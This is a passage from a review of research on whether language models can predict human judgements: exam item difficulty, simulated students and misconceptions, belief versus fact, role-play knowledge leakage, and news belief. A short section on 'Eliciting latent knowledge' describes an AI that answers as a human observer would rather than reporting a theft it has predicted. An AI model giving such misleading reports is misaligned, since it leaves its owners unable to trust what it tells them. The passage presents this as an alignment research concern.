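In the formula, θ is the examinee's ability and β is the question's difficulty. An examinee whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to a table of right and wrong answers gives estimates of both. Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as the examinees, so β measures how hard each question is for models.

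### Better solvers give better ratings, up to a point

The table shows the Spearman correlations between human difficulty and the ratings from five of the models. For the last column, the researchers averaged each model's ratings over four prompts, one with no role and three that asked for the view of a weak, average or strong student.

| Model | Medical | English | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Average | Average with roles |
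| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 solved more questions than GPT-4.1 but rated their difficulty less well, and Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not reliably help. But across all 21 models, the share of questions a model solved correlates at about 0.90 with its average score for rating difficulty, which supports the view that knowing more helps. Among the nine models that solved more than 90% of the questions, the correlation is only about 0.17. The drop may be due to the narrow range of accuracy among these models, but exam scores are still little help in choosing between them.

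GPT-5's low average also depends on the exam and the prompt. It had the best medical score of any model but one of the worst in SAT mathematics. Averaging over the four prompts raised its overall score by 0.13, the largest gain in the study, and cut GPT-4.1's lead from 0.10 to 0.04. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, since no single role helped consistently. Much of GPT-5's shortfall came from how the researchers prompted it, which favours the third view.

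### When the models sit the exam

The questions that models got wrong poorly predicted the ones people got wrong. The Rasch difficulties estimated from the models' answers correlated with human difficulty at 0.13 on the medical exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the others. Li and colleagues describe this as worse than the models' own difficulty ratings, but it is about equal to the average model's ratings and clearly worse only than the best models' ratings.

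The main problem is that the models made too few mistakes. On 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, more than nine in ten models answered correctly, so the models' errors can't show which of those questions people find harder.

Prompting the models to answer as a weak student usually changed their accuracy by about a percentage point or less. GPT-5's accuracy in SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4.1's on the medical exam rose from 89.5% to 90.6%. This is another example of hyper-accuracy, and it supports the view that models' knowledge makes it harder for them to simulate people. However, the researchers said little about what a weak student is like, because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the phrase.

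The models' difficulty ratings also barely predicted their own errors. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the average model had rated the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection. But the prompt asked about students, and a model that predicts students' difficulties well shouldn't be basing its ratings on its own difficulties.

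A model's uncertainty may predict which questions people find hard better than its mistakes do. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had 13 openly available models answer questions from the USMLE and the PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants. Ignoring the sign, the probability a model gave to the correct option correlated with human difficulty at up to 0.33 on the USMLE and 0.39 on the PANCE. For whether the model answered correctly, the correlation was at most 0.27 on either exam. These figures are for the best of the 13 models, so they somewhat overstate how well these measures predict difficulty.

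### Newer models get the order right and the level wrong

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested newer models on 201 of the same USMLE questions and 158 from the PANCE. The models rated each question's difficulty as a percentile, so an accurate model's ratings should average about 50.

| Model | USMLE correlation | USMLE average rating | PANCE correlation | PANCE average rating |
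| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 25 | 0.49 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 19 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 55 | 0.32 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.16 | 53 | 0.19 | 47 |

More capable models still rank the questions by difficulty more accurately, as the knowledge view predicts. In a 2024 competition on the same USMLE questions, the winning system scored only 0.25, even though its developers had trained it for the task. Opus 5's improvement on GPT-5's 0.36 is less certain, because the 95% interval for a score almost identical to Opus 5's on these 201 questions runs from 0.33 to 0.55, which includes 0.36.

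The two models with the best rankings also made the exams look much too easy, which fits the view that knowing more makes it harder to judge what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports the same tendency on a reading and writing test, where models that were more capable treated most questions as easy.

Calibration can correct part of the error in a model's average rating. Xiong and colleagues gave Opus 5 several hundred questions with their real difficulties and had it write a guide to five levels of difficulty. With the guide in the prompt, its average rating rose to 39 on the USMLE and 26 on the PANCE, but its correlations fell slightly. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, recommends correcting models' ratings against real results before anyone relies on them.

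Comparing questions in pairs did more for the order. In their study of judges and examinees, Xiong and colleagues asked six open models which of two questions candidates would find harder. They converted the choices into a scale with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which resembles the Rasch model but has a second question in place of the examinee:

P(question i is harder than question j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(dᵢ − dⱼ)))

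Pairwise comparison gave a better ranking than direct ratings in 11 of 12 cases. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the correlation on the USMLE rose from 0.35 to 0.42. The researchers combined the comparisons with the models' exam answers and simple features such as question length, using several hundred questions of known difficulty to set the weights. This combination did as well as Opus 5's direct ratings on both exams. A better question format can therefore make up for a weaker model, as the third view predicts.

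### Simulated classrooms

A researcher can simulate a class of students and count how many get each question wrong, instead of asking a model to rate its difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 631 mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They prompted ten open models to answer as 300 pupils at four levels of skill. Averaged over the models, the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated with the real share at 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the grade.

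Asking the same models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero, and GPT-4o did little better. In opinion surveys, by contrast, asking for percentages tends to work best. GPT-4o also reached a correlation of 0.55 when rating the difficulty of SAT mathematics questions, so the particular prompt may explain the poor results here.

In Acquaye and colleagues' results, the advantage in simulating pupils seems to belong to Google's Gemma family more than to models that are weak at mathematics. Acquaye and colleagues emphasize that weaker models simulated pupils better, which would support the view that knowledge gets in the way. Gemma models, which solved 56 to 83% of the questions themselves, did mostly beat Llama and Qwen models that solved over 90%. But Gemma 3 27B had a grade 8 correlation of 0.72 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.44, though they were about equally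 good at mathematics, solving 83% and 81%. Gemma 2 9B solved only 72%, and its correlation was 0.61, lower than that of the stronger Gemma 3 27B.

The simulated classes also predicted how many pupils would get a question wrong much better than which wrong answer they would choose. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47% of questions. Picking a wrong option at random would match a third of the time on questions with four choices and a quarter of the time on questions with five.

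A more specific description of the student can help a great deal. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had answered. They divided the topic into five skills and told the model which ones each simulated pupil had. One pupil might know how to simplify fractions but not how to borrow from a whole number.

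Without a profile, Gemini 3.0 Flash in thinking mode produced question difficulties that had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with the real ones. The correlation rose to 0.86 with randomly assigned profiles and to 0.90 with profiles in the proportions estimated from the real pupils. Because there were only 15 questions, the 95% interval around 0.86 is wide, from roughly 0.62 to 0.95, but its lower end is still far above 0.24.

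This is strong evidence for the third view. Telling models to "answer as a weak student" barely changed their accuracy in the earlier tests, but giving a capable model a list of missing skills led it to make mistakes on the questions people find hard. The model's ability still mattered. Gemini 3.0 Flash did much worse with its thinking mode off, at 0.54 with random profiles. Pupils simulated with the smaller Qwen 3.5 27B reached only about the average human level even when their profile included all five skills, so that model could not simulate the best pupils.

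### Misconceptions that disappear after any correction

A tutor needs a simulated student who keeps making a mistake until somebody explains it. Suppose the student works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The student should stop doing this after an explanation of borrowing, but not after advice about some other mistake.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven open models this way. They gave each model a problem and a student's wrong answer, told it to respond as that student, and then supplied one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, and *misaligned* feedback addressed a different but plausible one. *Generic* feedback said only that the answer was wrong. The last two are controls, because a model that merely reacts to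 being corrected will change its answer after all three. The researchers' Selective Flip Score measures the difference:

SFS = F(targeted) − ½ × (F(misaligned) + F(generic))

Each F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a thinking mode switched in 96% of cases after targeted feedback and 95% after each other type of feedback, for a score of 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B switched in 91%, 89% and 73% of cases and scored 0.10. No model scored above 0.14 on either of the study's datasets, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant.

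Models that were better at solving the questions scored lower, but part of this relationship follows from how the score is defined. Do and colleagues measured solving ability by how often a model switched its answer after generic feedback, and a higher switching rate automatically lowers the score. The thinking version of the Qwen model switched slightly more often than the ordinary version, which is consistent with stronger models solving the problem again from scratch.

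In another test, the models first had to explain the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, but abandoned the misconception as soon as they received feedback. They had the relevant knowledge about students but didn't keep using it, which supports the claim that models fall back on the correct answer, not the claim that they know too little about human error.

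However, the researchers based this standard on their idea of a faithful student, not on measurements of real students. Some students who hear only "that's wrong, try again" will find their own mistake, so the right score for a simulator is probably below 1, but nobody knows how far below.

When Do and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on examples in which students changed their answers only after targeted feedback, its score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on the other dataset. The score for Llama 3.1 8B rose by 0.45 and 0.09. Since these small models learned the behaviour from a few thousand examples, the failure looks more like a result of how models are trained than an unavoidable consequence of knowing arithmetic.

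### Simulators trained on students' own answers

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of real learners. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on many people's answers, then made a separate copy for each person. In chess, the copies predicted 51.5% of 30 players' moves. GPT-5.4 predicted 23.2% when its prompt included examples of each player's past moves, and a specialized program that predicts human moves from a player's rating predicted 45.4%.

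In multiple-choice mathematics, the copies predicted 63.8% of 15 students' answers and GPT-5.4 predicted 61.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-4o predicted only 51.2%, so the more capable general model did better, which gives some support to the knowledge view. In chess, GPT-5.4 was barely better than GPT-4o, which favours training on human behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also count it as a success when a simulated student reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance, which happened in 92% of the mathematics cases. Without Do and colleagues' controls, we can't tell whether the guidance led to the correct answer or the model simply solved the problem itself.

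*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to reproduce one misconception used it on problems where it did not apply, unless the training also included correct solutions. Models trained only on final answers, without the steps leading to them, did not learn the misconception.

Reproducing a particular student's error remains very hard. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the student's next message in real online mathematics lessons. Small Llama models trained on such lessons matched students' behaviour and wording better than prompted GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. But when the real student had made a mistake, the trained models made the same one only 5 to 8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 with ordinary prompts did so 2 to 3% of the time. Even when the prompt included a summary revealing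 the student's errors, GPT-4.1 reproduced the student's mistake in only 19% of cases.

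## Can models keep what someone believes apart from what is true?

Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that her uncle believes swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years. If she asks how long gum really stays there, the assistant might repeat her uncle's mistake. If she asks whether her uncle believes the story, the assistant might wrongly say no because the story is false.

### Repeating popular falsehoods

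Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, replied only "You smash a mirror." The largest version predicted seven years of bad luck.

Larger models usually did worse. The table shows how Lin and colleagues graded four sizes of GPT-3 with their standard prompt.

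| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false. Part of the decline therefore comes from larger models giving substantive answers where smaller ones gave uninformative ones. The largest model gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow noncommittal answers.

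The researchers also chose questions in a way that put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They tested the first batch on that model and dropped the questions it consistently got right. On the 380 questions they did not test beforehand, the largest model still did worse than the smallest, with an average truth score of 0.28 out of 1 compared with 0.38.

Lin and colleagues' main explanation is imitation. A model trained to predict text learns that "seven years of bad luck" often follows a broken mirror, and a larger model learns this better. To check whether the form of the questions was the cause, they turned a set of them into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these.

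A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, the best result in the study. The share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from vaguer answers.

### What later training changed

The trend did not last. In Lin and colleagues' paper, several newer models, whose developers had used human feedback, web search or more carefully filtered text, gave more true answers, and among the largest of them, truthfulness rose with size. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an update from January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size.

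Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability. The update attributes this to a "truthful orientation" that chat models acquire in later training. On this account, the training mostly changes which answer a model gives, and adds few new facts. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams and the version with preference training averaged 74.0%, which supports the claim that the training adds few new facts.

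Such training does not always make models more truthful. In the models tested in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25%. Most of the loss came from the stage in which models learn from example answers, which also lowered the OLMo 2 models' simulation scores.

Human feedback could teach a model to repeat human errors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Suppose the system predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and its owner asks whether the diamond will still be there. A "direct translator" would say no, because it reports what the system has worked out. A "human simulator" would say yes, because a person watching the video would think so. If people supply training answers only for cases they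 can judge correctly, the two give identical answers and training may produce either. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want to prevent this because the owner needs to know where the diamond is, but a human simulator would suit a pollster who wants to know what people would conclude from the video.

### Resisting a myth without knowing who believes it

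A high TruthfulQA score is evidence that a model resists misconceptions, but not that it can predict who holds them. The benchmark has no data on what the public believes. Lin and colleagues looked for questions that some people would get wrong, and "some" could mean 5% of the public or 60%. Their human score of 94% comes from one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access.

A model could also pass without having learned the myth. One that had never encountered the superstition about mirrors could still correctly answer that smashing one leaves broken glass, but it would have no reason to predict that anyone expects bad luck. Ziems and colleagues did find that base models with higher TruthfulQA scores predicted Canadian opinions somewhat better, but general ability could explain both the higher scores and the better predictions.

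The multiple-choice versions have a further weakness, because the wording of some answers reveals whether they are true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The January 2025 update replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then showed that a formula using six features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations, could correctly label 68.9% of the new version's answers as true or false. Negations helped most, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen.

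This does not prove that models use such shortcuts. Nearly all the models in the January 2025 update did better on the new version than on the old, even though the old version offered more clues. Namjoo and colleagues have also released a set of 476 questions on which their formula does little better than chance.

### Correcting a belief instead of confirming it

The KaBLE test measures the opposite error. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) used it to ask 15 models 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". Half of the 1,000 statements are true and half are false, but the right answer is always "yes" because the user has just stated the belief.

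On average, the models confirmed 92.1% of the true beliefs but only 54.4% of the false ones. GPT-4 confirmed 93.4% of the true beliefs and 22.0% of the false ones. When a false belief belonged to someone else, the models confirmed it much more often, about 80.7% of the time.

The published journal version covers 24 models. The table gives averages from Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

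| | Older models | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in judging false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when another person's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models were much better at recognizing false claims, yet they almost stopped making the error about other people's beliefs. If knowing the truth were enough to cause the error, it should have become more common. The remaining errors mainly concern the user's own beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues note that models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. A developer might want an assistant to correct users, but not when the question is what the user believes.

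KaBLE is also much easier than predicting public opinion, because the prompt states what the person believes and the model only has to report it. To predict how many readers believe the gum headline, a model would have to estimate a figure that isn't in the prompt.

### Why the wording of a belief matters

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person task with 18 ways of expressing a belief (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*). They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. This gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain".

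For "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points. The right answer is still "yes", because the user has stated the doubt. But if a model's answer depends on whether the doubt is reasonable, it will tend to be "yes" when the claim is false and "no" when the claim is true, which would produce a negative gap.

The models' written explanations point to the same cause. Nguyen and Salim had another model sort a sample of them by type and found that 43% involved checking whether the claim was true. For false claims, these explanations led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other types of explanation.

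To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows average accuracy on false claims. The first row combines the results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Wording | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four expressions of belief | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
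| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt removed most of the errors about ordinary beliefs, so the models evidently could do the task. Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion" because the models answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The instruction did not change the models' knowledge, which supports the view that question format matters more than knowledge.

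However, "yes" is always the right answer on this test, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. The instruction may also have made some models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim suggest checking for this by adding questions such as "Do I not believe X?"

A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers reduced the claim's weight in each model's internal calculations while it produced its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy in confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy in judging the same claims false, where the right answer is "no", fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model was not simply answering "yes" more often. The other nine models improved little or inconsistently. The study did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude.

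### Stories with no fact to remember

Models can separate belief from reality more easily when they have no stored fact to rely on. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used invented scenes. In one type, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna painting. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is.

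The researchers varied the order of the events so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour it read. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or gave answers that depended on the order, while three with about 7 billion answered reliably. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both older models now, made no errors.

Steele and colleagues also looked inside the models for a separation between belief and reality. They copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one prompt to another and observed how the answer changed. One part carried the colour, whether the question was about belief or reality. Changing a different part switched the answer between the real colour and the one a character believed was real. These models therefore seem to keep both colours available and select one when asked.

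The scenes were short and came from a few templates, so the result may not hold for richer stories. According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), earlier tests often found that models respond to what a character believes, but less reliably than people do, and that models can fail when a story is changed slightly.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Answering a question about a character is easier for a model than speaking as that character. Zhang tested this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (October 2026), using 480 short scenes. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model plays a bystander who knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the bystander speaks.

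A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave every scene a twin with a different hidden fact, such as a wallet in the basement. The measure is:

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

If 75% of replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 5% mention the wallet or the basement, net use is 70 percentage points. A model that only guessed would score about zero.

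Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for English speech that the prompt listed as inaudible to the character. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to favour one place made them choose it 49 to 63 points more often.

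In a separate question, Zhang asked each model whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. Some replies were contradictory, because the character described a conversation and then said they couldn't understand a word of it.

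Within two model families, larger versions generally used more forbidden content. Net use of foreign speech rose from 14 points in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 in the one with 9 billion. In Google's Gemma 4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 in the one with 12 billion parameters, then fell to 46 in the largest. This partly fits the view that knowledge interferes with simulating people, since a model has to understand Spanish before it can reveal what the mechanics said.

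The best proprietary models understood the speech but kept it out of their replies. The table shows net use, in percentage points, when the companion asked what the people had said. This question drew out more forbidden content than any other, so the figures for the 11 models are higher than their overall averages.

| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
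| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

When the character could understand the speech, the proprietary models passed on its content in about 99% of replies or more, so their low use of foreign speech did not come from refusing to talk. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use of foreign speech was 26 points but fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer. A model can therefore know something without revealing it in character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large but did about as badly as the small models, so size alone does not explain the difference.

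Good behaviour could depend on prompt details that should not matter. In another set of scenes about inaudible speech, the largest Gemma 4 model's net use rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Changing several features together raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A researcher who tests a simulator with one prompt format therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with another.

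Zhang suggests that models treat role-play as writing fiction, where the author knows everything and often translates foreign speech for the reader. When the 11 models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, net use was only 6 points lower than in role-play. Turning on a thinking mode made little difference for most models that had one.

The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. Zhang replaced each hidden event with the part the character could see, such as Alex seeming to put something away. Average net use of the hidden information then fell from 61 points to zero across four kinds of such information, and characters could still report what they had seen. A pollster simulating readers who saw only the headline could leave a fact-check out of the prompt, but that would not remove what the model learned about gum during training.

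## Do models predict which news people believe, share and click?

News headlines are a good way to test whether a model can set aside what it knows. Fact-checkers have established whether many headlines are true, and researchers have asked large numbers of people whether they believe them. Publishers and researchers also want to know whether people will share or click on a headline. People sometimes click on stories they doubt or choose not to share stories they believe, so a model may predict one of these reactions well and another badly.

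### How well people tell true news from false

Pfänder and Altay combined the results of 67 articles, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of 2,167 news items. They expressed discernment as *Cohen's d*, which makes results from different rating scales comparable:

d = (average rating of true news − average rating of false news) / standard deviation

Average discernment, the gap between people's ratings of true and false news, was 1.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), which is large. If the standard deviation were 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the gap would be about 2.2 points. People rated true news higher than false news in 298 of the 303 separate estimates.

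People misjudged true news more than false news, with a skepticism bias of 0.32. This bias was smaller and less consistent than discernment, with 203 of the 303 estimates showing skepticism. A simulator therefore has to reproduce doubt about true news as well as belief in false news. Only making a well-informed model's simulated readers more gullible would not reproduce that doubt, which is the larger error.

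Readers' politics affected how much they trusted the news but had no clear effect on how well they told true from false. Skepticism bias was 0.58 for headlines that favoured the other side and −0.20 for headlines that favoured the reader's own side, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. A simulated Republican should therefore give lower ratings to headlines that favour Democrats, whether they are true or false.

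The figures also varied with how researchers asked the question. Discernment was 1.28 in studies with a four-point scale and about 0.91 in studies with a yes-or-no question. Participants were more skeptical of headlines with a picture than of headlines alone. These comparisons are between different studies, so the scale and the picture may not have caused the differences, but the level of belief a simulator needs to reproduce clearly varies. It may also vary by region, and 88% of the participants came from the United States and Europe and only 2% from Africa.

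An analysis of 31 American studies, described in the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, found that older adults, Democrats and people who think more analytically were better at telling true news from false. Education made no significant difference, so a model playing someone who left school at 16 may wrongly predict that this person is easier to fool.

### When a model judges the news for itself

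The simplest way to learn how a model judges news is to ask for its own verdict. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. It compared their answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert reviewers assess news sites against fixed standards. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, are now well behind the best.

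The six models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick also wrongly rejected 35% of the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. All six models rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left.

The models did almost as well without the homepages. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only each site's web address and scored the answers with F1, a measure of classification that is 1 when there are no errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models had evidently learned a good deal about the sites' reputations during training.

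Fifty ordinary readers in Rome and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure to judge 27 Italian news sites. Each person, and the model, ranked five criteria chosen from a list of six, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and then called the site reliable or unreliable. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable. People's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's, and the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

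The agents gave their own verdicts, however, and nobody asked them to predict what the 50 people would say. Their disagreement with people shows that a model's verdict is a poor substitute for readers' own, but a better prompt might still have produced good predictions. The human sample was also small and young (average age 28) and may not be typical. Pfänder and Altay cite research in which the public's trust in news outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings in the United States and Europe.

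Even where people and the model agreed, they may have done so for different reasons. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually put ownership transparency (whether a site says who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last when they did. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. People and the model would probably agree about a sloppy, anonymous site full of false stories, but they could disagree about a well-written site with a hidden owner. A simulator that has matched readers on the first kind of site may therefore fail on the second.

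Loru and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations between words where people reason about content. An article in Scientific American makes a similar argument about headlines, based on how models justified their verdicts. This evidence is indirect, because the reasons that a model or a person gives for an answer may not describe how they reached it. The rankings show that the model and the participants stated different standards, which is a concern for polling, but they don't show what produced the verdicts.

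### Simulated crowds that agree with each other too much

In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated people could replace the volunteers who check claims on social media. They created 50 language-model agents whose ages, education and politics roughly mirrored those of 200 real people who had already judged a set of claims. Ten agents judged each of 70 political and social statements from 2022. Each agent chose a web page as evidence, read a summary of it that GPT-4o had written, and rated the statement on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true".

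The researchers averaged the ten ratings and converted the average to true or false. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B classified 67 of the 70 statements correctly, compared with 62 for the human crowd. Agents running on Mistral 7B classified 63 correctly, and those on Gemma 2 9B classified 62.

Gemma's total was the same as the human crowd's, but its agents did not behave like a crowd. Costabile and colleagues measured agreement within each group using *Krippendorff's alpha*:

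α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same answer to each statement and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On the true-or-false scale, it was 0.154 for people, 0.881 for Llama's agents and 0.933 for Gemma's. Suppose that half of all answers were "true", so two answers picked at random would differ 50% of the time. Two people judging the same statement would then disagree about 42% of the time (0.5 × (1 − 0.154)), and two of Llama's agents about 6% of the time.

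Costabile and colleagues count this consistency as a strength, along with the finding that the agents' age, gender and politics hardly affected their performance. In a simulation of the public, such uniformity is a serious fault, because the profiles were supposed to make the agents differ. Gemma and the human crowd each misjudged eight statements, but not necessarily the same eight.

*Impersonating the Crowd* (La Barbera, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing knowledge against simulation. The researchers had six open models judge political claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. They scored the models on whether their judgements were correct and on how often they matched particular people's judgements of the same claims. Each of 600 personas was based on one crowd worker, and the model judged the six claims that this worker had judged. The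 researchers tried nine prompts and reduced all the answers to true or false.

The results give some support to the view that knowledge helps. On one set of 120 statements, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small were the most accurate models when they answered as themselves, at 72% and 62%. They also agreed best with the workers overall. When the prompt asked for the person's internal monologue, they matched 62% and 63% of the workers' answers.

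The wording of the prompt also made a large difference, as expected under the third view. When the prompt described the person as taking part in a research study, Mistral Small's agreement fell from 63% to 39%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The published account is inconsistent about Qwen 2.5 32B's results with this prompt, giving an average agreement of 39% in one place but describing its scores as concentrated between 60% and 70% in another.

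A model that matches a worker on 62% of statements may predict that worker's answers slightly better than another worker's answers would. Agreement between workers was also low, with an alpha between 0.09 and 0.14. If the researchers calculated alpha from the true-or-false answers, and about half of those were "true", two workers would have agreed only about 55% of the time.

A model could also reach such a figure without any information about people. Suppose workers judge 60% of statements correctly. A model that labels every statement correctly will match them 60% of the time, and a less accurate model will usually match them less often. To separate factual accuracy from the ability to predict people's judgements, a researcher has to look at statements that most people get wrong. The workers' averaged judgement was wrong on 22 of the 120 statements, but La Barbera and colleagues do not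 report the models' agreement on those separately.

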